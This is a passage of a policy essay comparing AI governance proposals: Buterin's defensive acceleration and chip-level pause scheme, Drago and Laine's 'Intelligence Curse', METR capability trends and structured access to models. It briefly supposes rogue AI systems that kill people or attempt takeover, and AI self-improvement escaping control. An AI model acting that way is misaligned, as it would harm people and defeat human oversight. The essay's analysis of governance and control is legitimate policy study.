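Verdon, founder of the computing company Extropic, is better known online as Beff Jezos, a leading voice of effective accelerationism (e/acc). He debated Buterin on a podcast that the venture capital firm a16z released on 25 March 2026 and reposted on 9 April. The notes to the a16z crypto show's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) summarise e/acc as the view that progress is the only path forward, and d/acc as the view that careless acceleration risks a loss of control. According to a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration* (2026), the two men discussed whether anyone can or should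 steer AI progress, and how open source and decentralisation affect who benefits from it.

Whether people can steer technology matters most for d/acc. If they can't, the word "differential" means nothing and little separates Buterin's position from Verdon's. Buterin's best evidence that they can comes from environmental policy. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels became cheap after decades of public concern and funding. In those cases, though, people could watch the damage build up for years and then correct it, while the first serious AI catastrophe might leave no time for a correction.

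AI is also harder to steer than refrigerants or solar panels because one model has so many uses. Subsidising vaccines doesn't help anyone make a biological weapon, but a government that funds a model capable enough in virology to design vaccines can't easily be sure that the model will be no use to an attacker.

Buterin also disagrees with e/acc about military technology. He thinks enthusiasm for it assumes that the leading power will reliably be on the right side, and he does not want the future to depend on that assumption.

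### Clean air

People worry most about easy attacks in biology, and Buterin's main answer is to make indoor air safer. In a story set in 2042, a new virus appears, laboratories publish its genetic sequence, and people update their pocket air testers to detect it. Filters and ventilation already remove much of the virus from buildings, and open-source instructions for a vaccine will follow within weeks. About 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak ends in two months.

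Partial measures can be enough to stop an outbreak, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. One case would then lead to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If cleaner air halves transmission, each person infects 1.5 others and the tenth round has about 58 new cases. If masks and staying at home then prevent 40% of the remaining infections, each person infects 0.9 others and the outbreak dies out.

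The main attraction of d/acc as an answer to small-actor misuse is that its defences don't require anyone to identify the attacker. An air filter works on a virus whether it came from a terrorist, a careless government laboratory or a bat, and a landlord can install one without a licence.

But the margin is small. If a virus spread from each person to ten others, the same measures would still leave each case infecting three more, and filters do little against diseases that spread by touch, food or insects. Refitting the world's buildings would also take many years, whereas people can download a new model in hours. So Amodei seems right to expect that biology favours the attacker for now, even if Buterin is right about the longer run. Buterin hopes for fast vaccines that clinics anywhere could make with ordinary medical equipment, but equipment that lets clinics do this may also bring more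 people closer to making a pathogen. Bostrom, by contrast, suggested leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies.

### Proof without identification

Buterin's digital defences include zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic calculations that convince another person that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. A website that wants to keep out thousands of fake accounts run by AI will often demand a phone number or an identity document, which leaves somebody with a record of who visited. A zero-knowledge proof avoids creating that record.

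Many passports contain data that the issuing government has digitally signed. A user's phone could check that signature and send a website a proof that the user is a citizen of a certain country, along with a code that is always the same for that passport on that site. The site would reject a second account with the same code, so nobody could use one passport to open many accounts there. The site would not learn the person's name or passport number.

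However, the government that issues the passports decides who counts as a person. It could invent citizens to flood a debate or refuse documents to its critics, and people could rent out their passports. The proof is still valuable because it greatly reduces what websites and officials learn about users.

### Do defensive tools stay defensive?

Buterin wants tools that are "naturally more effective when used to build and to protect" than to destroy, and he admits that the line between the two is not always clear. A useful test is to ask what happens when the attacker also has the tool. An air filter in a terrorist's house harms nobody. A program that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, so it protects a hospital only if the hospital can repair its systems before an attacker strikes. A vaccine is usually harmless, but a state that secretly vaccinated its own people could release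 the disease with less fear of the consequences.

*reply to vitalik on d acc* (2025) describes Buterin's scheme as two separate axes: defence versus offence, and small groups versus big ones. On that reading, many excellent defences do not favour small groups. A national missile shield protects millions of people but gives them no independence from the government that operates it.

Tools that pass both tests are hard to fund, because it is difficult to charge for a product that nobody controls. Balvi, a fund that Buterin helped to create, finances open-source work on vaccines, disease detection and clean air. He has also proposed "deep funding", in which human jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Competing AI models extend those judgements to thousands of projects, and the estimates from the models that best match the jurors determine how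 the money is divided. This might spread a budget fairly, but somebody still has to supply the money, and refitting buildings costs far more than maintaining software.

### Liability if time is short

One criticism of Buterin's first essay was that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, there may not be time to build all these defences, so societies must also slow the dangerous technology. Buterin found this especially compelling, and in 2025 he set out what he would support if the risk was high and superintelligence perhaps five years away.

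Buterin wanted rules that would not go out of date quickly. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. He rejected the complaint that the bill threatened open source, but he thought the threshold was fragile. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million, and developers were spending more of their computing on running models than on training them.

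Buterin's first choice is liability, because a court can consider harm from any kind of system. He would hold users liable first, since they decide what an AI does. That would encourage companies to build tools instead of independent agents. These tools, which he calls "mecha suits for the human mind", would closely follow a person's intentions. Starting with users would also give companies less reason to close their models or investigate their customers. Many users could not pay for a catastrophe, but he argues that most of an AI company's customers are not that poor and would demand safe products.

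He would also assign responsibility to deployers, who offer AI as a service, and developers, who build it. Developers of open-weight models might escape responsibility because they cannot control what others do with their work. Buterin accepts this, partly because he expected the most powerful models to be closed. He thinks the law can reasonably demand more from companies that keep control of a product than from those that give it up. That would protect open research, but it would also reward a company for releasing a dangerous model and disclaiming responsibility for it.

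The most original target of Buterin's liability proposal is the owner of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe. A laboratory whose DNA machine made a pathogen, or a data centre that unknowingly hosted an attack, would share the cost. Owners would then have a reason to secure their systems even if no one caught the attacker. But a small clinic might be unable to afford either the security or the insurance, and move everything to one of a few giant cloud companies. Capping small owners' liability, or funding their security with public money, would reduce that pressure towards concentration.

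Buterin concedes that liability does not bind "above-the-law" actors such as militaries. His version of liability also has the same limit as Harris's, since no company or insurer could pay for the damage from a severe pandemic.

### A pause button in the chips

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing by about 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He suggests building a secure component into industrial AI hardware but not consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if it received a valid signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties.

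The same signatures would authorise every machine, so the three bodies could not block one company's chips while allowing another's. They would have to keep the whole industry running or stop all of it. Buterin also suggests requiring proof that the bodies had published the signatures on a blockchain, a shared public record, which would prevent secret authorisations.

Buterin's rule requires all signers to approve continued operation, so any one of them can stop it by refusing to sign. The table compares this rule with two looser ones. It assumes, for illustration, that each signer independently fails to sign in one week out of a thousand because of a lost key, a cyberattack or a mistake.

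| Signatures needed | Who must agree to continue | Who can stop all the chips | Chance of an accidental stop in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | Any one signer | All three together | Almost zero |
| Two of three | Any two signers | Any two together | About 0.02% |
| Three of three | All three signers | Any one alone | About 14% |

Buterin's rule works very well against a government or company that captures one of the three signers to keep the chips running, because the other two must also agree. One honest signer could also maintain a pause even if everybody else demanded an end to it. However, a captured signer can shut down industrial AI everywhere, including any systems that hospitals, banks and power companies have come to rely on.

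More often, a signer might only threaten to withhold its signature. For example, the government that hosts one body might let the weekly deadline approach to press other countries to lift sanctions. Its own data centres would stop too, which makes the threat less believable if its economy depends on AI. The threat is most believable from a country that uses little AI or has hidden some unlocked chips.

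A procedure for replacing signers would weaken this sort of blackmail, but it could also be used to remove an honest signer who refused to end a pause. Two-of-three signing seems a better rule for ordinary times. It would make both blackmail and accidents much rarer, though one signer with good evidence of danger would have to persuade another. A three-of-three rule might make sense only for restarting the chips after a pause.

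### Would the pause work?

The scheme would need to start early. Suppose the world's industrial AI computing power doubles every year, every new chip has the lock from now on, and no old chips are retired. Locked chips would provide half of that computing power after one year, 90% after about 3.3 years and 99% after 6.6. If superintelligence is five years away, a government that waits for clear warning signs before fitting the locks would act too late.

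Buterin considers computing power a more reliable target than training cost because the best AI has depended heavily on it through several generations of technology. But cheap, capable models weaken this argument too, because they do more with whatever computing power remains. He regards the pause and liability as temporary measures, and estimates that a laptop can do what a supercomputer could do about five years earlier.

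Militaries are the other major difficulty, and Buterin thinks they are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. Any safety law would by default exempt a government's own armed forces and the companies close to them. A lock in the hardware makes exemptions harder to grant, and inspectors could check machines at random, but a state with its own chip factories could make chips without the lock. If a pause stopped 98% of the world's computing and one army had secretly kept half of the rest, that army's share would rise from 1% to 50%. Unless inspectors can get into factories and military data centres, a pause could give power to the militaries Buterin fears most.

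The lock also depends on its cryptography, because anyone who could forge the three signatures could ignore a pause. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that the US government and a group of large technology companies have urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption after recent advances in code-breaking. Chips that accept updates could switch to a stronger method, but whoever controls the updates could also remove the lock.

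To a considerable extent, this scheme recreates the centre that Buterin distrusts. Three bodies would be able to shut down much of the world economy, and he does not explain who would appoint them. However, they would have far less power than the operators of Bostrom's panopticon. They could not read anybody's messages or reserve the best chips for their friends, and the scheme would not cover consumer hardware. They would also be easier to monitor than a body that decides case by case, because they could only approve or refuse everyone at once.

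The pause is also modest compared with some newer plans. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Like Buterin, its authors want to slow AI and disperse it, but a delay of well over a decade gives governments much longer to cheat or change their minds.

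### "Balance of power"

Buterin turned from safety to power in *Balance of power*, a December 2025 essay. He describes fears of big business, big government and what he calls the big mob, large crowds that can turn on people with no leader to hold responsible. He argues that societies need all three, because companies build things, governments keep order and mass movements change culture. He wants all three to be useful without any of them dominating.

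A large organisation can often use its size to grow faster than its rivals. Slow, difficult coordination used to limit this advantage, as did the spread of knowledge when staff changed jobs and competitors copied products. Automation weakens the first limit, since a small group can now run an enormous operation. Proprietary software and hardware weaken the second, because a company can sell the use of a product to billions of people while keeping the ability to change it.

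In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin discussed why a small lead can widen when growth is faster than exponential. With steady exponential growth, a company that is six months ahead of its rival stays ahead by the same ratio. But if each company's capability is inversely proportional to the time left before its growth would become infinite, the same six-month lead produces a widening ratio. The leader is 10% more capable when it has five years left, 50% more capable when it has one year left, and seven times as capable when it has one month left. Real growth would hit some limit before becoming infinite, but the leader might already be dominant by then.

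Buterin proposes making diffusion compulsory. Governments can impose common standards, as the European Union did when it required USB-C charging ports. They can tax products according to how proprietary they are, with no tax for companies that share their technology. They can also protect people who make products work together without the original company's permission, for example by writing an independent app for a social network. This last method requires the least from governments, which mainly have to stop companies from suing. The tax requires much more, because officials must judge how proprietary each product is, and companies will lobby them over those decisions.

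These measures suit chargers and social networks better than frontier models. Sharing a plug design gives nobody a weapon, but according to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sharing a model's weights removes any chance of keeping it from criminals. Buterin would reply that defensive technology makes diffusion safe, but nothing in his plan ensures that the defences arrive first. A tax break for publishing models would apply immediately, while defences such as clean air would take years to put in place.

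He raised a possible way round this in 2023, when he wondered whether the public might accept banning the most advanced AI and requiring everything below that threshold to be open source. Nobody would have a model that others were forbidden to have. Somebody would still have to set the threshold, and if they set it too high, the mistake would be impossible to reverse. But a single public threshold that applies to everyone leaves less room for favouritism than a list of approved companies.

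### The case against a trusted leader

In November 2026 Buterin applied the same reasoning to AI companies that put safety first. The writer Scott Alexander had criticised a campaign for employees of frontier AI companies to resign and warn the public. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) attacks Plan C, an alternative that Alexander wanted to keep open. Under this plan, safety-minded companies race to build the largest possible lead. Near the dangerous threshold they pause together, work on making one AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up.

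Buterin thinks this amounts in practice to the openly nationalist argument for winning the race, because both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys". He applies a test Alexander once used, asking whether a method works better for good people than for bad ones. Racing for a lead works equally well for both. If three companies each believe that only they can be trusted, all three will speed up. Alexander can answer that a careful company that drops out leaves the race to careless ones. He still supports a worldwide pause, as Mowshowitz noted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), so he and Buterin disagree mainly about what to do if governments never agree to one.

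Buterin had himself moved closer to favouring a slowdown. Earlier that month, Francis's *Crypto Bubble Check* (2026) reported that he backed slowing the race to build AI data centres. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he also suggested a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's weights between countries, so that no organisation held them all. A thief would have to rob every site, and a government that seized one would have only a fragment. If running the model needed every fragment, each host country would also have a veto, with the same opportunities for blackmail as the weekly signatures. A veto over one model would do much less damage than a veto over the world's AI chips, so the sandbox is the safer place to test whether rival governments can share control.

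## Drago and Laine: prevent catastrophe, spread AI, strengthen democracy

Buterin wants ordinary people to hold their own defences. The writers Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine start from another source of ordinary people's power, which is that governments and companies need their work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series, they argue that AI could end that need and leave most people with little influence over their governments and employers. Drago and Laine propose to prevent AI catastrophes, spread AI widely and make institutions more democratic.

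### How people could lose their bargaining power

A government funded by taxes on people's earnings has a selfish reason to pay for schools and hospitals, since educated, healthy people earn more. It also needs soldiers, police officers and clerks, any of whom may refuse to serve. Companies have a similar reason to treat skilled employees well, because those employees can leave for a competitor.

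Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken these incentives in stages. Companies first stop hiring beginners, then lay off staff in waves, starting with the most junior. Eventually even exceptionally talented people can no longer rise, so those who already own capital or control AI keep their positions. A state that gets most of its revenue from those people has little financial reason to look after anyone else. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse. It needs no conspiracy, unlike an automated coup, because each company may just be cutting its costs.

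*The Intelligence Curse* supports the argument with history. Bronze weapons were very effective, but bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large infantry armies, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Drago and Laine think liberal democracy spread partly because free, educated people made industrial states richer and stronger. If AI makes states strong without such people, competition between states could start to work against liberal democracy.

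Being needed has not always made people free, however. Feudal lords depended on serfs, and plantation owners on slaves. Workers gain bargaining power only if they can also refuse work, organise or leave, so keeping people economically useful would not protect them without political rights.

### The comparison with oil states

The name comes from the resource curse, the theory that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have worse government because their rulers can live on resource income. Most published studies find that resource wealth harms democracy, but some careful ones find no effect, an effect only under certain conditions, or a benefit. Some supporters of the theory think it may hold only for certain periods, such as the years after the oil price rises of the 1970s.

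Cato Institute's *Curse or Blessing* argues that the quality of a country's institutions decides the outcome. Its example is the American shale boom, which it credits to secure property rights, favourable taxes, light regulation and competition among about 13,000 small oil companies. The example partly supports Drago and Laine, because ownership of the shale industry was widely spread, while frontier AI has a handful of leading developers.

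*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, applies the same theory to AI but overstates the evidence. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many Venezuelans are very poor, but Saudi Arabia and Oman have used oil money to give their citizens public jobs and subsidised services. Those two monarchies support a narrower claim, that a ruler with enough income of his own can keep people comfortable without letting them vote him out.

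One objection to Drago and Laine is that AI will create such abundance that nobody will need bargaining power. They answer that greed and rivalry have no natural limit, and that people should worry about any arrangement in which they have no power, however well it treats them at first.

Norway, the usual counterexample, was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, but Norwegians still work, pay taxes and staff the government. Its experience is good evidence that strong institutions can manage a windfall, but not that they would last if citizens' work had almost no economic value. Even the harshest oil monarchy depends on people to serve in its police and army, and AI might end that dependence too.

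### Why the three parts depend on one another

Drago and Laine work backwards from their goal of strong democratic institutions. They think institutions alone would be unstable, because powerful people would have a growing incentive to weaken them, perhaps while the reforms were still under way. So ordinary people must keep some economic power, which requires spreading AI. But spreading AI also gives it to criminals and terrorists, and fear of an attack gives governments a reason to take control of it. Drago and Laine therefore want to make catastrophe unlikely before spreading AI.

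*The Intelligence Curse* rejects doing this by locking AI down. Drago and Laine criticise Bostrom's panopticon, the campaign group PauseAI's plan for a global body with power over AI training, and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's idea of a national AI project. All three would give a few people control of a decisive technology and, once AI did most of the work, of the economy too. Drago and Laine compare this to the dictatorship that Lenin promised would wither away and that Stalin inherited.

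Drago and Laine considered such plans politically impossible in 2025 but expected a disaster to change that. In their view, a malfunction or a small crime committed with AI would lead to little new policy. A mass-casualty attack clearly traceable to AI would lead to dramatic centralisation, as would a rogue AI that killed many people or was caught trying. They therefore think anyone who cares about liberty should want protective technology in place beforehand.

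This is a good argument against one route to concentrated power, but it applies much less to the others. Companies also grow because large data centres and large customer bases are profitable, and governments want control of AI to gain an advantage over rival countries. Better vaccines would not change either motive. Drago and Laine make an exception for rivals, saying in a footnote that restricting the AI of totalitarian states reduces the risk of concentrated power. Somebody has to decide which states are totalitarian and enforce the restriction.

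The order of the three steps is also logical rather than chronological. Companies are already spreading AI, and nobody has asked them to wait for the defences. If AI spreads faster than the defences, Drago and Laine's reasoning implies that an attack will follow, and then a government takeover.

### Averting catastrophe

Drago and Laine mainly ask governments to fund crash programmes for protective technology, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort that sped up Covid vaccines in 2020. They agree with Buterin about defensive technology but ask more of the state than he does.

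In biology, governments would require companies that make DNA to order to check who their customers are. Most screening of orders looks for known pathogens, so suppliers would also use AI to estimate whether an unfamiliar sequence could cause a pandemic. Governments would pay for laboratories to test sewage for anything multiplying quickly, and would ban research that creates potential pandemic pathogens. If an outbreak began, ultraviolet lamps in ventilation systems could kill germs in the air. So could a vapour of triethylene glycol, an industrial chemical that Drago and Laine describe as safe to breathe.

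In computer security, Drago and Laine worry most about old software that runs physical infrastructure at organisations with little technical expertise. They want AI to rewrite this software from scratch and to help prove mathematically that important code does what it should. They also want research on alignment, which aims to make AI pursue the goals its creators give it, and on control, which aims to keep even a badly aligned system from doing harm.

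Drago and Laine still rely on some gatekeeping, since customer checks and order screening restrict access, but they apply it at a better point. A DNA supplier sees a small group of customers and one kind of product, whereas an AI company looking for would-be poisoners has to read everybody's questions about everything. The supplier's check intrudes much less on privacy and leaves the general-purpose model available to the public. However, a determined attacker needs to find only one supplier, perhaps abroad, that does not check.

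### Diffusing AI

For the next few years, Drago and Laine want AI to complement workers instead of replacing them. It should make their work more valuable, as a hammer does for a carpenter. They ask developers to build advisers, search tools and forecasting systems that leave planning and exceptions to people, rather than a single agent that does the whole job. They compare this to the personal computer, which gave many people a technology that could have served only large organisations.

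Drago and Laine also want people to control the AI they use. A small business could adapt a model to its own knowledge, run it on its own hardware or in a data centre whose operator cannot read its files, and keep its data away from the large AI companies. Open-weight models would hold prices down. Drago and Laine worry about an AI worker that costs $20,000 a year, a price a company would gladly pay to replace an employee but few employees could afford.

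Frontier prices have gone well beyond that example. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day. Someone with a cheap local model could hardly compete with them.

In the longer run, Drago and Laine expect few people to compete with AI directly. They propose giving each person agents closely aligned with their judgement and taste. The agents would earn money for their owner, and the state would tax the owner's income instead of the agents' activity. Companies could not let an AI own assets or sit on a board.

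The tax proposal is clever because it would keep government revenue flowing through citizens. But only the law would make the government depend on them for that revenue. If the real work happened in a few data centres, a government could tax those directly whenever relying on citizens became inconvenient, and a company that rented out the computing could cut off people's access. *Position* urges governments to tax AI while they still have a reason to care about voters. The tax proposal is just as urgent, since a government that no longer needs its citizens has little reason to adopt it.

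### Democratising institutions

The third part uses AI to give institutions more information about what people want, and to give people more information about what institutions do. An AI that knows a citizen's views could represent them in consultations. AI auditors could inspect confidential records and report only whether an organisation had kept its promises. Other systems could track which companies lobbied for a bill and how they changed it.

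Drago and Laine also recommend conventional reforms such as limits on money in politics, stronger anti-corruption laws and a more competent civil service. They want courts and legislatures to work faster, because a president or prime minister with AI could otherwise act many times before a judge issued a single ruling. They also suggest a public fund that owns shares in highly automated companies and pays part of the proceeds to citizens.

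Drago and Laine trust AI advisers too much. They describe language models as offering something like a "point-of-view from nowhere", without a personal agenda. This overlooks 80,000 Hours' warning that AI advisers could favour the companies that built them. Guarding against that would require independent testing and a choice of suppliers.

The public fund would provide income, but a government that controls the fund can cut payments to its opponents. Citizens would have more leverage if they owned shares and voted them directly, which would also fit better with Drago and Laine's wish for people to own power instead of borrowing it.

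### Did they have seven years?

Timing matters a great deal to this programme because people are supposed to gain skills, savings and a share of the AI economy while their work is still valuable. Drago and Laine used data from the research organisation METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) rates tasks by how long they take human experts. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task at which it is expected to succeed four times out of five. Drago and Laine calculated that, if the trend at the time continued, this horizon would take almost seven years to reach month-long tasks and almost nine to reach year-long tasks.

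The trend has since steepened. In the original measurements, the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. METR updated its measurements again in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is about 3.6 months and that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

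The table applies each rate to the same starting point, the 80% horizon of 25 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes this figure from METR. A working month of 167 hours is about 400 times as long, or 8.6 doublings. METR reports these rates for 50% success but says the 80% trend is very similar.

| Doubling time | Period or update | Month-long tasks at 80% reliability |
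|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2019 to early 2025 | August 2030 |
| 131 days | Models since 2023 | September 2028 |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | March 2028 |
| 89 days | Models since 2024 | September 2027 |

Drago and Laine's figure pointed to early 2032. They probably counted every hour in a month, about 730, which adds two doublings. Even by that definition, the November rate gives a date in late 2028. That cuts their seven years by about half, and most of the remaining time may be lost too.

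Measurement error makes little difference to this. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that uncertainty about the human completion times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. At the November rate, the horizons grow by that factor in a little over four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis.

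METR's own staff have also underestimated AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that in January she expected the best 50% horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A model released soon afterwards had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and by March she considered her forecast much too conservative.

### Benchmarks and real work

Drago and Laine also said that METR's tasks were unusually clear software problems, and that vague, context-dependent work would take AI longer. This argument has held up much better than their seven-year figure.

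METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do all jobs. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. They resemble the work of a new contractor more than that of somebody who knows the organisation, and a computer can score the answers. In the November update, METR also asked models to design tests that its researchers could use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of the designs useful, although the newest models came much closer than those from a year earlier.

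In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Udinmwen reports that agents at OpenAI independently complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses Google's and OpenAI's own data to estimate that the 80% horizon in real work is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, for the same models.

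How much extra time this gives people depends on the rate of growth. If AI's performance in real work lags the benchmark by a factor of 33 but improves at the same rate, AI will close the gap in five doublings, or about 18 months. People gain many more years only if performance in real work also grows more slowly. Naam finds that at OpenAI, from June to October, the horizon in real work lengthened much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted, but a few months of data from one company aren't conclusive.

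AI could shorten the time again by speeding up AI research. Drago and Laine expected gradual progress, with data and robotics as bottlenecks, and hoped that companies would use scarce computing power to sell services instead of automating research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

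*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public therefore has to plan for the end of its economic bargaining power without most of the best evidence of how soon that might happen.

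### Jobs in 2026

Early in 2026, the American labour market did not look like the start of mass replacement of workers by AI. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) cites February figures of 4.4% unemployment, 7.6 million people out of work and a loss of 92,000 payroll jobs. It cautions that layoffs at large companies do not prove that AI replaced those workers one for one.

These numbers give little sign that the curse had arrived, but they could miss its early stages, because a company that stops hiring beginners lays nobody off. Drago and Laine would expect such hiring freezes first, but an ordinary slowdown causes them too. A lasting fall in workers' share of income, or in the share of tax revenue that comes from them, would be a better warning sign.

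### If nobody controls the AI

*The Intelligence Curse* assumes that powerful people can make AI do what they want. If they can't, it hardly matters where governments get their tax revenue. Mowshowitz thinks that if AI begins to improve itself as soon as current trends suggest, everyone will likely die. If he is right, spreading AI and making cheap local models would at best waste time and at worst give more people access to a dangerous technology.

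Drago and Laine acknowledge the danger, so they include alignment and control in the first part of their programme. They add that a rogue AI would find it harder to take over if many people had capable AI. They concede that such wide access helps only if AI self-improvement is fairly slow. If one system could quickly surpass all the others, the priority would be never to create it. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic makes that concession more important than it was in 2025.

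Solving the technical problem would not solve the economic one, because an AI that reliably obeys its owner would let that owner replace workers. Alignment research could therefore make the intelligence curse more likely even as it reduces the risk of extinction, unless the same techniques also serve people who do not own a data centre.

### If competition favours full automation

A more practical objection is that companies will not keep people involved once AI works better alone. Suppose that each AI failure costs the customer $500, and that a human checker charges $60 per task and catches 90% of failures. The checker saves an average of $450 per failure, so hiring one is worthwhile only if the AI fails on more than about 13% of tasks. If each failure costs $5,000, that threshold drops to about 1.3%. People would stay involved longest where mistakes are expensive, but each improvement in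 reliability would remove some of them.

Drago and Laine agree that human help will probably become uncompetitive eventually, but they think a temporary advantage is still worth extending because it gives voters time to respond and lets more people gain a stake in the AI economy. They also think that local knowledge, which no central planner can easily collect, will keep distributed control efficient for a while. In 2025 they could cite Cursor, a coding tool that keeps a programmer in charge, as the fastest-growing AI start-up.

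The people who gain most from the extra years may not be the people who need protection. Drago and Laine admit that tools which help workers could also raise the rewards for exceptional talent and make incomes more unequal. A brilliant programmer might become rich enough to own part of the AI economy, while a call-centre worker only kept a job for three more years. Governments face a similar problem abroad. Drago and Laine's account of how competition shapes states implies that a country that pays to keep people involved may lose ground to one that does not.

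Drago and Laine have since founded Workshop Labs to build personal AI models that stay under their users' control. The company will test whether enough customers will pay for such models while the largest developers sell agents that do whole jobs on their own.

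## Graduated access: deciding who may use which capability

Drago and Laine would make catastrophe unlikely before spreading AI, but a company with a new model has to decide now who may use it, whether or not the world's water utilities have repaired their software. It can also choose something between publishing the model and locking it away. In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, worked out the theory of these intermediate options. He starts from the fact that a trained model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use, so a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. Companies that make DNA to order already do something similar, sending customers the DNA but keeping the machine that makes it.

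Shevlane describes two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use a model, for what purpose and how much. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model used for medical diagnosis could refuse customers who plan to diagnose patients, which is easier than removing medicine from the training data. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building a copy that lacks the restrictions. Without them, use controls offer little protection, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its filters.

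Shevlane doubts that a developer can make a model safe by publishing only part of it. When researchers at Microsoft released a chatbot called DialoGPT, they left out the last piece of code, which produces the text, because they worried about offensive replies. Anyone who found a substitute for that code online had the whole chatbot, while the file was useless to people who could not replace it. A developer also cannot take a file back or stop people from passing it on. Shevlane therefore prefers to keep the model on the developer's computers, where customers have to log in.

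Under this arrangement, outside researchers can no longer open the model and study how it works. Shevlane suggests that they could send the developer an analysis program to run, and the developer could return the results. This would recover some of the lost research benefit, provided the developer agrees to run the program.

### Does this centralise power?

Shevlane considers the objection that structured access gives power to developers, who may decide for commercial reasons. He replies that others could make the decisions. A government could set the rules, as it does when it forbids shops from selling alcohol to children. Alternatively, an expert body could run a shared platform for many developers' models and decide who gets which capability.

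He also questions whether open release distributes power at all. Someone who downloads a model can use it as they like but has no say in how others use it. Some tools mostly help people who are already powerful. Handcuffs are easy to buy, but owning them does not give someone the power to arrest people, and an employee who obtains software for monitoring workers cannot use it to monitor the boss.

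The handcuffs comparison suits surveillance software better than general-purpose models. A tenant doesn't need legal authority to have a model read a lease, nor does a small firm need it to have one check its own software. Shevlane's point about outside rules is stronger, but the institutions he describes don't exist yet, so for now the developer decides by default who gets access.

### Tiers for open-weight models

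Developers now use most of the range between a closed model and an open one.

| Arrangement | What users get | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | Everything |
| Chosen partners | Use of the model over the internet, with few filters | Monitor the partners and cut them off |
| Verified users | Use over the internet, with filters adjusted to their work | Monitor users, narrow their access or end it |
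| Public service | Use over the internet, with all the filters on | Monitor users, change the filters, close accounts |
| Download for approved researchers | A copy of the weights | Enforce a contract, if it learns of a breach |
| Open-weight release | A copy of the weights for anybody | Almost nothing |

*Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, applies the idea of tiers to open-weight models. Developers would release a model only as widely as they could show was safe. Anyone could still download most models. If a frontier model exceeded a defined risk threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, much as medical researchers now apply for UK Biobank data. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, which would let them use the model without obtaining its weights. Government AI safety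 institutes would lead the work on thresholds and tests, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. The think tank accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers, which would leave most of the world without them.

The restricted download looks like the weakest tier. Suppose 500 approved researchers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights in a year, through theft or carelessness. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%, and a single leak turns the restricted download into an open release. Everybody then has access to the model's abilities, so the harm isn't limited to a particular group, as it is to the patients when medical records leak. The sandbox is therefore much better for a model that exceeds a serious risk threshold. Some researchers are trying to make weights that resist retraining or to erase dangerous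 knowledge from a model before release, but the Centre for Future Generations regards these methods as early-stage.

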